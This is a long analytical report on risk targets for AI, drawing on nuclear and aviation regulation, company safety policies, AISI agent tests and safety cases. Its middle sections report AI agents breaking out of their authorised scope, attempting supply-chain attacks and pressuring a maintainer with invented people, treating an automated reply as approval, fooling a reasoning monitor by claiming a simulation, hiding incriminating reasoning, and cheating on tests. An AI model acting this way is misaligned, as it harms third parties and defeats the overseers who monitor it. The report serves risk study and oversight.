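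This overstates the empirical support for the aviation figure, which also depended on an assumed number of failure conditions. Manufacturers' data mattered more later, when they had to show that a design met the limit. AI developers lack that kind of data for most of the steps between a model's answer and a death. The Forum's objection therefore justifies limited trust in a calculated risk, but it is a poor reason to avoid stating an acceptable level of risk.

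In 2025, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued that AI developers had taken over the vocabulary of safety engineering and changed its meaning. They called this "safety revisionism". In nuclear and defence work, the terms refer to levels of risk that society has accepted. Governments have not agreed on such a level for AI, so companies have been deciding for the public how much risk to take.

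OpenAI's 2023 policy supports the charge about vocabulary. As Koessler and colleagues point out, it used the term "risk thresholds" for levels defined by what a model could do, not by the likelihood and severity of harm. The contrast with nuclear power is less sharp than Khlaaf and Myers West suggest, because the NRC's commissioners, not society, chose its 0.1 percent figure. But they did so after public workshops and a published draft, whereas the public had no comparable chance to challenge the AI companies' thresholds.

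### A failure rate set by a public authority

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a public authority, rather than developers, decide how much risk is acceptable. They observe that the main AI laws and frameworks require companies to manage risk without setting a numerical limit on it. In their scheme, the authority first sets the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of conditions in which the system must work. It should do this openly and before any testing, because no engineering calculation can determine how much failure a society will accept.

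The developer or an independent body then tests the system against the number:

1. Testers choose an input that the system classifies correctly, such as a photograph of a pedestrian.
2. They make many slightly altered copies, for example with glare or a scratched lens, and record how confident the system is in its best wrong answer each time.
3. They fit a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, to these scores, and calculate the chance that a wrong answer would pass a set level of confidence.
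4. They repeat this for many inputs, average the results, and add a margin for sampling error.

If the total is no higher than the authority's limit, the system passes. Testers don't need access to the system's internal workings, and anyone who doubts the result can repeat the test.

Levy and Perl illustrate the scheme with a car's automatic emergency brake. They take aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour and divide it among glare, lens damage and sensor noise, weighted by how often each occurs. But in aviation 10⁻⁹ is already one share of a larger limit, and it applies to aircraft that may carry hundreds of people. An authority that followed the scheme would have to work out its own figure for cars, starting from an acceptable number of road deaths.

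The test also can't verify a limit that low. Levy and Perl calculate the sampling margin with Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. A margin of t with 99 percent confidence requires about 2.3 / t² inputs. If t is 10⁻⁹, that is 2.3 × 10¹⁸, which would take about 73,000 years to test at a million a second. A margin of one in 1,000 needs only 2.3 million. The method is therefore practical for a part with an independent backup, much like the statistical tests that EASA expects for learned components.

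Its other limits matter more for general-purpose models. The bell curve often doesn't fit when the inputs are sentences with typing errors. In one experiment with language models, the estimate was still close, at 94.44 percent against a true value of 94.61, but the formal guarantee doesn't hold without the right distribution. The certificate doesn't cover conditions outside the agreed range or deliberate attacks. It measures only how stable the system's correct answers are, so it leaves out inputs that the system gets wrong from the start. It also doesn't cover a person persuading a model to help with a weapon, which is the kind of harm that most capability thresholds address.

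The order of the work carries over to such models. An authority would have to state the acceptable failure rate before a company had a result to defend. Levy and Perl say that no major jurisdiction has done so.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a code that companies can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. It applies to the most advanced general-purpose models, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. It includes most of the steps Koessler and colleagues proposed but sets no top-level goal.

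A company that signs must develop scenarios for each serious risk, model how the harm could happen, and estimate its probability and severity. The estimate can be a range of probabilities for a range of damage in euros, or a word such as "moderate". The company must also define measurable risk tiers based on the model's capabilities, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. It may include risk estimates in the definition of a tier but does not have to. It must then explain why these tiers keep each risk and the overall risk acceptable, and it may proceed only if the risks are acceptable.

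The Code does not specify how much risk is acceptable. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies decide this themselves but must set their criteria in advance, which stops them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. However, a company can later revise its criteria if it records how and why. A company's first framework is due four weeks after it notifies the Commission of such a model or two weeks before the model goes on the market, whichever comes first.

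Applicants under the NRC's Part 53 also propose their own measures of risk, but the NRC must find them acceptable before it grants a licence. Under the Code, companies send their frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office, but the Code doesn't require the Office to approve the tiers before release.

The Code also requires a safety margin to allow for abilities that improve after testing, tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do, and safeguards that users get around. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin must be, and a company would struggle to put a number on it. For the NRC's core-damage target, the margin on worst-case figures is a factor of five. A company that sets its tier at a test score of 50 percent instead of 70 also leaves a margin, but nobody knows how much the risk changes between those scores.

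Companies must estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. Reactor licensing has no counterpart to this requirement. A reactor's power and design stay largely the same after licensing, whereas AI developers plan for each model to be more capable than the last.

### What company policies do

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviewed current practice in April 2026 and found that developers mostly use capabilities as a proxy for risk, without stating the likelihood and severity of harm. They also often leave out the safety margins that the Code requires. Some developers, such as Meta, use a threshold as the point at which to stop development or withhold a model. Anthropic and OpenAI require stronger safeguards at each higher level of capability. This approach resembles aviation's development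 assurance levels, where the severity of a failure determines how rigorous the work must be.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), a comparison by a group that campaigns on AI risk, lists the policies in force in late 2025. In the three largest developers' policies, a harm scenario produced the thresholds, not a stated level of risk:

- **Anthropic (version 2.2, May 2025).** One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy didn't state how likely an attack would have to become.
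- **OpenAI (version 2, April 2025).** The policy defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is half of a risk threshold, since it gives the severity but not the likelihood.
- **Google DeepMind (version 3.0, September 2025).** Some thresholds referred to additional expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm is probability multiplied by severity, so this came closest to a level of risk, but the policy gave no figure for it.

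Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 around published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported that the company had also dropped its pledge to pause development when safeguards are inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The consequence of crossing a threshold therefore depends partly on what rivals are doing, and the NRC's health objectives have no equivalent condition. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI also planned to rewrite its safety rules.

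Thresholds can also be too strict when they are based on scenarios without probabilities. Koessler and colleagues noted in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to a catastrophe, not how likely that was. A threshold set this way would restrict an ability that is dangerous in principle even if few people with bad intentions could use it.

Many developers also judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found no agreement on the baseline, which may be human performance, the world before such models, the company's previous model or a competitor's current one. They warn that a moving baseline can hide a steady rise in total risk. If each model may be 10 percent riskier than the one before, the tenth successor can be 2.6 times as risky as the original, even though every release met the standard. Aviation's original rule,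 that new aircraft should do no worse than existing ones, avoided this by using a fixed accident rate.

The policies also give little guidance on how to add risks together. A reactor analyst can sum the risks from every accident because each is a chance of death. AI companies would have to combine deaths from a weapon with money lost to hackers and damage to public trust, and they mostly judge each risk separately. The policies don't total the risk across companies either. If ten developers each stayed within the same annual limit on deaths, the public could face ten times that limit. Similarly, people living near a plant with several reactors can face several times the NRC's targets when those targets apply to each reactor.

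## Building an AI surrogate target: a worked derivation

No AI policy in force starts from an acceptable number of deaths and works down to an event that a developer can count. An AI regulator that wanted to do this could borrow the NRC's goal, but it would have to choose its own event, and nobody has measured the probability that such an event would be fatal.

### What could play the part of core damage

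Core damage works well as a surrogate for four reasons. Operators can tell when it has happened. Nearly every reactor accident that could kill people nearby damages the fuel first. The plant's owner controls the pumps, valves and procedures that prevent it. And the study of Surry gave the NRC staff a figure for the chance of death after core damage. A regulator can check three AI events against the same criteria: the theft of a model's weights, a safeguard failure that gives a user dangerous help, and an AI agent's action on real systems beyond what its operator authorised.

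A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, so theft could be very serious. Theft is also hard to notice because the original stays in place. Developers have some control over the risk. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its most capable released model at the time, OpenAI encrypts saved copies of the model and restricts access to them. But a thief looks for the weakest point, and the NRC left sabotage, a similar risk, out of its safety goals because it had no basis for measuring it.

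Weight theft most clearly fails the requirement that harm depend on it. A criminal can misuse a model through the ordinary service or somebody else's account. EM360Tech, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic investigated claims of unauthorised access to its restricted model Claude Mythos Preview through an outside vendor. Such access would not have required the weights. Some developers also publish their weights, so misusing those models requires no theft.

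More of the harm from misuse passes through safeguard failures. A common kind is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a way around the safeguards of every system it examined, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The time its testers needed to find a general method of bypassing a model's rules rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. This time measures how hard an attacker has to work, but a surrogate target needs the number of failures per year, which also depends on how many people try and how long they persist.

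Levy and Perl cite experiments in which small changes in wording switched leading models between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20 percent of the time. Such failures are therefore probably common, but most probably do no harm, because many of the people asking are curious or lack the skill to use the answer. The developer may not notice the dangerous ones, since the filter that should have flagged the conversation is often the one that failed. The developer also can't see what the user does next.

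An agent is a model that does a task by itself, running programs and using websites. Its operator gives it a scope, such as a list of the computers it may attack in a security test. An action outside that scope usually leaves traces in network records, accounts or code, so investigators can often reconstruct it. The developer trains the model and often also runs the monitoring. Nobody has measured how often out-of-scope actions lead to deaths, but owners of the affected systems can report the damage.

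Any harm that an agent does by exceeding its orders involves this event by definition, but harm that a malicious user intends does not, because an agent that attacks a hospital on its user's instructions has stayed within its scope. In its account of preparing Astra for release, OpenAI treats these as two pathways to severe cyber harm and requires safeguards against both. A regulator would therefore need at least two surrogate targets and would have to divide the top-level goal between them, as with the tank that could either leak or catch fire. Out-of-scope action is easier to work through, because testers have begun to count it.

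### Dividing 170 deaths a year

Every input to this calculation is an assumption. Suppose that AI agents may add no more to an average American's risk of death than a reactor may add to its neighbours' risk of early death, 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year. With about 340 million people in the United States, the total is

340,000,000 × 5 × 10⁻⁷ = 170 expected deaths a year

The regulator divides this by the average number of deaths that one out-of-scope action causes. If we also suppose that agents carry out a billion tasks a year, dividing the result by a billion gives a rate per task. The last column of the table uses the 3/n rule to show how many tasks agents would have to complete without such an action to demonstrate that rate.

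| Assumed average deaths per event | Events allowed per year | Allowed rate per task | Event-free tasks needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 170,000 | 1 in 5,900 | 18,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,700 | 1 in 590,000 | 1.8 million |
| 1 | 170 | 1 in 5.9 million | 18 million |
| 100 | 1.7 | 1 in 590 million | 1.8 billion |

Under the same goal, the country could accept an out-of-scope action every three minutes if each caused an average of 0.001 deaths, but fewer than two a year if each caused 100. No evidence about AI agents rules out either value.

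The other assumptions also affect the answer. If the regulator protected the world's eight billion people, the total would rise to 4,000 deaths a year. If it kept half of the American total for misuse and split the rest among ten developers, each would be allowed 8.5 deaths a year. The borrowed goal permits far more deaths here than it does for reactors, because the NRC applies it only to people within a mile of a plant. If 1,000 people lived that close to each of 50 sites, reactors at the limit would cause 0.025 early deaths a year.

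A legislature could settle all of those questions by choosing, but how many people an out-of-scope action kills is a matter of fact. The NRC staff could take the equivalent figure for reactors from a plant study. For AI agents the figure is unknown, and its plausible values differ by a factor of at least 100,000. The permitted frequencies differ as much, so they depend mainly on which value is assumed.

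A regulator that knows nothing about a link can sometimes assume the worst. For the chemical tank, assuming that a leak always kills a given neighbour made the limit a hundred times stricter. For AI agents, the worst case is that each out-of-scope action kills everyone in the country. That assumption would set the limit at one such action in two million years, and agents took several in 2026 alone.

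Experience may not reveal the average either. Suppose that one out-of-scope action in a million disables a vital service and kills 100,000 people, and that the rest kill nobody. The average is 0.1 deaths per event. A regulator with records of the first 100,000 events would have a 90 percent chance of finding no deaths, and might then reasonably conclude that the average was close to zero.

A limit on deaths also leaves out the kind of harm that agents have done so far. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) lists recent cases, including one in which OpenAI's agents breached the software platform Hugging Face and another in which an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal and reached non-public files. A regulator could set the goal in money instead, which would make the link easier to measure because victims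 can add up what an intrusion cost them. Somebody would still have to choose an acceptable annual loss, which the NRC considered doing for reactors but never did.

### What testers have counted

To compare a real product with the table, an analyst needs the number of tasks, the chance that an agent goes out of scope on a given task, the chance that nothing stops it, and the number of deaths that result. Developers know the number of tasks. The best public figures for the chance of going out of scope come from two AISI tests.

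AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July test in which AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on simulated networks. In each run, the agent's task was to break in and find a protected piece of data. AISI gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block help with attacks. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations.

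The most serious case was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that other people install. The agent proposed the code to a public project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

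Ten runs in 122 is 8 percent. With so few runs, sampling error alone leaves a range of about 4 to 15 percent for the true rate under these conditions. The rate also varied by model. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs in 43 attempts, or 21 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other in 35 attempts, or 3 percent. The remaining five models had no incidents in 44 attempts, though their combined true rate could still be as high as about 7 percent.

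Those ranges are valid only if the runs were independent, and they were not. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. The runs therefore provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs would, just as diesel generators that share a cause of failure provide less protection than independent ones, and the true uncertainty is wider.

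In September AISI published a second test, run entirely in simulation and again with the classifiers off. According to Help Net Security, GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. AISI then reworded its instructions to confine the agent to a list of local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets.

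Astra often requested permission before attacking. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never requested permission.

### Why a test rate is not a deployment rate

If agents went out of scope on about 8 percent of a billion ordinary tasks a year, that would be 82 million times, nearly 500 times the loosest limit in the table. Nothing suggests that this is happening. AISI's agents were trying to break into computers with their filters off, and in some runs a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within its scope. OpenAI adds that the July prompt named several systems as out of bounds but did not explain how the agents were allowed to use the internet. An ordinary task, such as tidying a spreadsheet,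 involves none of these conditions.

The failure data for Surry's diesels did not have this problem, because a diesel does much the same thing when it starts for a test as when it starts in a blackout. The plant's start records were therefore reasonable evidence of how reliably the diesels would start in a real emergency.

The published rates for GPT-5.6 Sol vary widely by test. In AISI's tests, it went out of scope in 3 percent of the July runs and completed a simulated supply-chain attack in 6.3 percent of the September runs. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 percent of runs in AISI's cyber evaluations, compared with 7.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Cheating meant taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to achieve the task's goal. According to OpenAI's launch material, as quoted in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks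 Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* by the software security company Socket, Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48 percent of cases.

Even the ranking of models can reverse from one test to another. In the OpenAI test that gave Sol 48 percent, Astra scored zero. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. Yet in AISI's simulation, Astra completed the forbidden attack more than four times as often as Sol. Both sets of results could be right, because AISI's 29.2 percent counts completed attacks and so depends on skill as well as willingness. A model that attempts fewer attacks may finish more of them.

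Test conditions differ from real use in ways that can push the rate up or down. Turning off filters and setting impossible tasks should raise it. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, or it may behave worse because it infers that nothing real is at stake. AISI called this its main limitation.

Anthropic has evidence on the second possibility from its assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. In a simulation of the most serious incident, which had involved Mythos 5, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic was cautious about how far the result applies to real systems.

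That caution is reasonable, but the original incident weakens the case for dismissing simulated results. In that incident, Mythos 5 also said repeatedly that it was in a simulation while it was on the real internet, and ignored considerable evidence that it was wrong. A model that readily mistakes real systems for simulated ones may behave in real use much as it does in a simulation.

Tests can also miss behaviour. Anthropic's pre-release checks did not reveal that its models had a problem this severe. Anthropic had acknowledged in an earlier document on Mythos Preview that the most concerning behaviours appeared only later, during monitored internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Long tasks on connected networks are hard to reproduce in a short test.

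### What a billion uses could show

Data from real use avoids the gap between test and deployment, and AI services accumulate it very quickly. By 2012 all the world's power reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years. By mid-2025 ChatGPT was handling about 2.5 billion prompts a day. Agent tasks are longer and fewer, but at the assumed billion a year, agents would complete 18 million in a week. If none went out of scope, that would be enough to show they met the limit for events that kill one person on average. Showing they met the limit for events that kill 100 would take about 21 months.

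No reactor owner or aircraft manufacturer can gather evidence this way. For AI, the rate of a rare event may be the easier part of the calculation to bound, provided that developers detect the events and neither the model nor the way people use it changes.

Detection matters because a clean record only bounds the events that someone would have noticed. If monitoring catches a fraction q of them, n tasks without an alarm show that the true rate is below

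3 / (q × n)

If q is 10 percent, the developer needs ten times as many tasks. But q is uncertain, and it may be zero for some kinds of event.

Anthropic first searched for such events in about 141,000 transcripts of security exercises in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It later found a fourth, which had gone unnoticed since January 2026, in a group of transcripts that the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. This second search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

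The four incidents comprised seven runs, or one in 69 million of the transcripts in the wide scan. The three incidents from the first search comprised six runs, or one in 23,500 of the transcripts in that search. The two rates differ by a factor of about 3,000 because most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave the agent little opportunity to do anything similar. Aviation has a milder version of this problem when it chooses whether to divide by flight length or by one hour. A regulator would have to define what counts as a use before any rate per use meant much.

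Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Another set, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, in which the model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository and 15 systems installed it. The model had written in its reasoning that everything was simulated, and the monitor accepted this too.

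This is a common-cause failure, since one false claim defeated both the model's restraint and the check on it. If a developer relied on that monitor alone, a billion tasks without an alarm would provide no evidence about how often such failures occur. The problem may grow, because OpenAI found that Astra has more control than Sol over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there.

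The requirement that the model stay the same is harder to meet. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has already succeeded GPT-6 Astra, the model in AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks. The newer model broke into AISI's most difficult simulated network in all 12 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would manage it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

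The strictest limit requires 21 months, which is longer than developers now keep a leading model in place. A developer could argue that a new model is similar enough to the old one for the old model's record to count. For Claude, the replacement models seem to behave better, since the simulated rate fell from about 80 to 30 percent. But such a large change also suggests that one version's record is a poor guide to how the next will behave.

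The 3/n rule assumes that future tasks resemble past ones, but people give agents longer tasks and wider access as they come to trust them. A low failure rate among ordinary users also doesn't bound the rate among attackers, who learn and search for inputs that make the agent fail. One of their techniques is prompt injection, which hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read. In OpenAI's tests, Astra resisted 99.79 percent of attempts in one set of prompt injections, up from 96.23 percent for its predecessor. If each attempt had an independent 0.21 percent chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would still have an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

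### Extrapolating from small tests

A developer wants to know the rate before release, when it has thousands of test results rather than billions. OpenAI's simulation of 54,000 tasks could show only that the rate was below 1 in 18,000, even if it had found no misbehaviour. That bound meets the table's loosest limit but is far short of the others.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, estimated rare behaviour without waiting for it to appear. Because a model's answers vary, each prompt has some probability of producing a given bad answer. Most of these probabilities are so small that the answer is unlikely to appear when testers ask once. But testers can often calculate them from the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, or estimate them by asking many times.

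The method then extends the pattern in the worst prompts. An invented example uses prompts whose probabilities thin out in the regular way that the method assumes:

- 1 prompt in 10 has at least a 10⁻⁸ chance of producing the bad answer.
- 1 prompt in 100 has at least a 10⁻⁴ chance.

Each time the exponent of the failure probability halves, the share of prompts with at least that probability falls by a factor of ten. If that pattern continues, 1 prompt in 1,000 has at least a 10⁻² chance of failure, and 1 in 10,000 has at least a 10⁻¹ chance. A tester with 100 prompts, the worst of which almost never fails, can therefore predict that a service that receives 10,000 prompts will get one that fails often.

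Jones and colleagues tested forecasts of behaviours that included giving instructions for dangerous chemicals and, for agents, seeking power. The forecasts covered up to a thousand times as many prompts as the researchers had used. In the chemical tests, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasting a thousandfold beyond a test of OpenAI's size would reach about 54 million tasks, enough for the table's limit at one death per event but not at 100 deaths.

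This is an advance, and a factor of ten is small compared with the uncertainty about deaths per event. But it has the same weakness as a long service record, because the forecast holds only if real prompts come from the same mixture as the test prompts. It also works only for behaviours that somebody has thought to look for. Extrapolation can't reveal a group of prompts that produce different behaviour from all those in the test, and Anthropic's four incidents happened in an unusual setting, security exercises that were accidentally connected to the internet.

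Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, studied much rarer outputs, with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. In a paper presented in 2025, they found that the best approach was to give the model inputs that make the rare output more likely, then adjust the estimate to account for this. But they used very small models and looked only at a single next word, which is very different from an agent's choices over 30 hours of work.

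The bell-curve method that Levy and Perl propose for certifying image classifiers also extrapolates beyond the observed failures. Researchers checked it against exact calculations on the small collision-avoidance networks designed for drones, and the results differed by less than 1 percent. The exact method took hours and failed on slightly larger networks, while the estimate took under 16 minutes. No comparable exact calculation exists for a large language model, so the only way to check an extrapolation there is to wait and see whether it comes true.

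### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Even a perfect estimate of how often agents go out of scope would fill in only one link. Reactor analysts join such links with probabilistic risk assessment, and Ziosi and colleagues name Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues among the few who have adapted established risk methods to advanced AI. Their paper, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), sets out a procedure for assessors:

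1. List the aspects of the system that could create a hazard, such as its abilities, its specialised knowledge, and the tools and access it has.
2. Trace the pathways from each aspect to harm to society. Assessors work forwards from the system and backwards from the harm, much as reactor analysts use event trees and fault trees.
3. Place each pathway in a band for likelihood and a band for severity, using common reference scales.
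4. Record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice.
5. Combine the results into a report card with an overall estimate of risk.

The procedure's main strength is completeness, because working through a fixed list of aspects makes it harder to overlook a whole class of accident. Early reactor studies, for example, overlooked fires and accidents during shutdown. The procedure would also have required someone to write down that an agent in a security test had internet access, and to ask what the agent might do with it.

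Its numbers are weaker because the bands depend largely on judgement. The Surry analysts also relied on judgement, but mainly where counted data ran out. For AI agents, an assessor might have one counted number, taken under unusual conditions. If the assessor can place each of four links within a band that spans a factor of ten, multiplying them could give a range that spans a factor of 10,000. That range would still be narrower than the one in the table, but too wide to show whether a product meets a limit.

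A group led by SaferAI, a French non-profit, has tried to replace some of these bands with estimated distributions. In late 2025 it published nine models of cyberattacks that use AI. Each divides an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they strike, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Human experts, and language models standing in for experts, used scores on hacking tests to estimate these factors. A simulation then combined the estimates many times to show the uncertainty.

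This comes closer than the report card to what the NRC staff took from the Surry study, because it connects something a developer can measure to an amount of harm. But the link rests on opinion about what a criminal could do with an AI that scores higher on a test, and there are few past attacks to check it against. The risk models cover people who use AI as a tool, so they could help set a target for safeguard failures. For out-of-scope actions by agents, the nearest thing to consequence data is a handful of incident reports. A regulator that wanted a better estimate could start by requiring developers to record the damage from each incident.

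## Assuring AI systems when the numbers are missing

Nobody can yet say how often an AI agent will cause serious harm in ordinary use. When aircraft and reactor regulators lack a failure rate, they require stricter checks where failure would be worse, defences against a specified attacker, and independent barriers. AI companies and researchers proposed versions of all three in 2026. Some came into use after July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked another company.

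### Grading rigour by severity

Aviation's development assurance levels set how rigorously a part must be developed, based on the worst effect an error in it could have. To do the same for AI, an assessor would list a model's functions, find the worst credible failure of each, and require more evidence and more outside checking where that failure could kill people. In an aircraft, the program that dims a cabin light can have a different level from the one that moves the tail because the two are separate. A general-purpose model uses the same weights to draft letters and to find security flaws, so its level would depend on the worst credible failure across all its uses. Nearly every advanced model would then end up at the top level, and the scale would no longer distinguish between them.

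Grading each use separately makes more sense. *AI Safety* (2026), a paper on designing assurance into AI systems, allows the boundary of what is assured to be drawn around a model alone, an agent with its own guardrails, or the agent together with the monitoring around it. A model that only answers questions about a library's opening hours needs less scrutiny than the same model with administrator access to a hospital's network. OpenAI already does something similar. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), its strictest controls apply to Astra, which it thought might have reached a critical level of hacking ability, and to other cyber-related work.

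The "AI Assurance Levels" that researchers proposed in January 2026 grade something else. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define four of them by how much an outside auditor can see and how far others can trust its conclusions:

- **AAL-1** matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly judge one system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all developers of advanced models.
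- **AAL-2** gives the auditor more non-public information and covers risks across the whole company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important.

An aviation level depends on how severe a failure would be, whereas an AAL reflects how much the auditor knows. An AAL-2 audit could find, with good confidence, that a company's safeguards are poor. A regulator could combine the two by letting severity decide which AAL a company needs, but it might then require a level that nobody can deliver. Aviation has already faced this problem, and EASA responded by expecting no machine learning in parts that need level A or B.

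Another scheme from the same month, *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), rates each stage of a system's life from 1 to 4 and gives the whole system the rating of its weakest stage. If four stages score 4 and a fifth scores 1, the overall rating is 1, even though the average is 3.4. This rule is right when a mistake at any one stage can cause harm. The lowest rating means assessors didn't get enough access to judge, so a company can't improve its result by withholding records.

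### From affirmative safety to safety cases

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposed putting the burden of proof on developers. A regulator would set an acceptable level for each kind of risk, and the developer would have to show that its activities stayed below it. Its example limits were 1 in 100,000 for a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons, the same for widespread loss of control over AI, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock.

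They gave no time period for these figures, which matters a great deal. If loss of control would kill everybody, a 1 in 100,000 chance per year would put each person's risk at twenty times the NRC's limit on early deaths. The same chance spread over a century would put the annual risk at a fifth of that limit.

The developer's evidence could come from the model's outputs, its internal workings, its training and the company's own practices. In one proposed test, examiners would prepare models that give identical answers on the test inputs, but some of the models would disregard instructions when they infer that nobody is watching. The developer would have to identify these deceptive models from their internals alone. Wasil and colleagues acknowledged that research on model internals had not yet produced findings that would meaningfully strengthen a safety argument.

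Companies later accepted some duty to make the argument, but no regulator set the levels. Anthropic promised in its policy to make an "affirmative case" once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The case would explain how Anthropic had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the evidence for this part of the policy at 10 percent because Anthropic had not said how it would collect any.

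Older industries call such an argument a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. It needs a claim, evidence, and reasoning that connects them. An invented example for an AI test might run:

- **Claim:** the agent can't reach the internet during this test.
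- **Reasoning:** the test machines have no outside connection, and an alarm sounds if one opens.
- **Evidence:** a map of the network, a record of failed attempts to break out, and a log of alarm tests.

A critic can challenge any line of this, for instance by asking whether the map includes the service that looks up web addresses. Anthropic published sketches of safety cases in 2024 and said that full ones could run to hundreds of pages. It also thought that a case should ideally end with a bound on the probability of catastrophe, which is the number that is missing.

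Safety cases can fail badly, because the people who write them usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. In 2009 an official review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. Those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about thirty years.

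### What OpenAI would require before a run continues

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, guards against this kind of complacency. It covers reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure for starting or continuing such a run:

1. The training team documents how it discourages bad behaviour, how it contains the model and how it monitors it.
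2. Another team member writes a dissent that looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate assessment of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case, including the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run.
4. During the run, training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time.
5. If somebody finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company starts a plan to pause all the affected runs.

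Auditors and internal oversight bodies must also have enough access to check the argument. In November, Raj (2026) reported in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every research job that runs agents. However, outsiders can't see how demanding the approvals are.

OpenAI calls the safety case an "aspirational north star" and accepts that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines don't cover the use of finished models.

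The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the list but doubted, with good reason, that completing all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) equates "safe enough" with posing no unacceptable risk, so a safety case needs a defined level of acceptable risk. The published guidelines describe good practices but set no such level, so two reviewers could read the same file and reasonably disagree about whether it passes.

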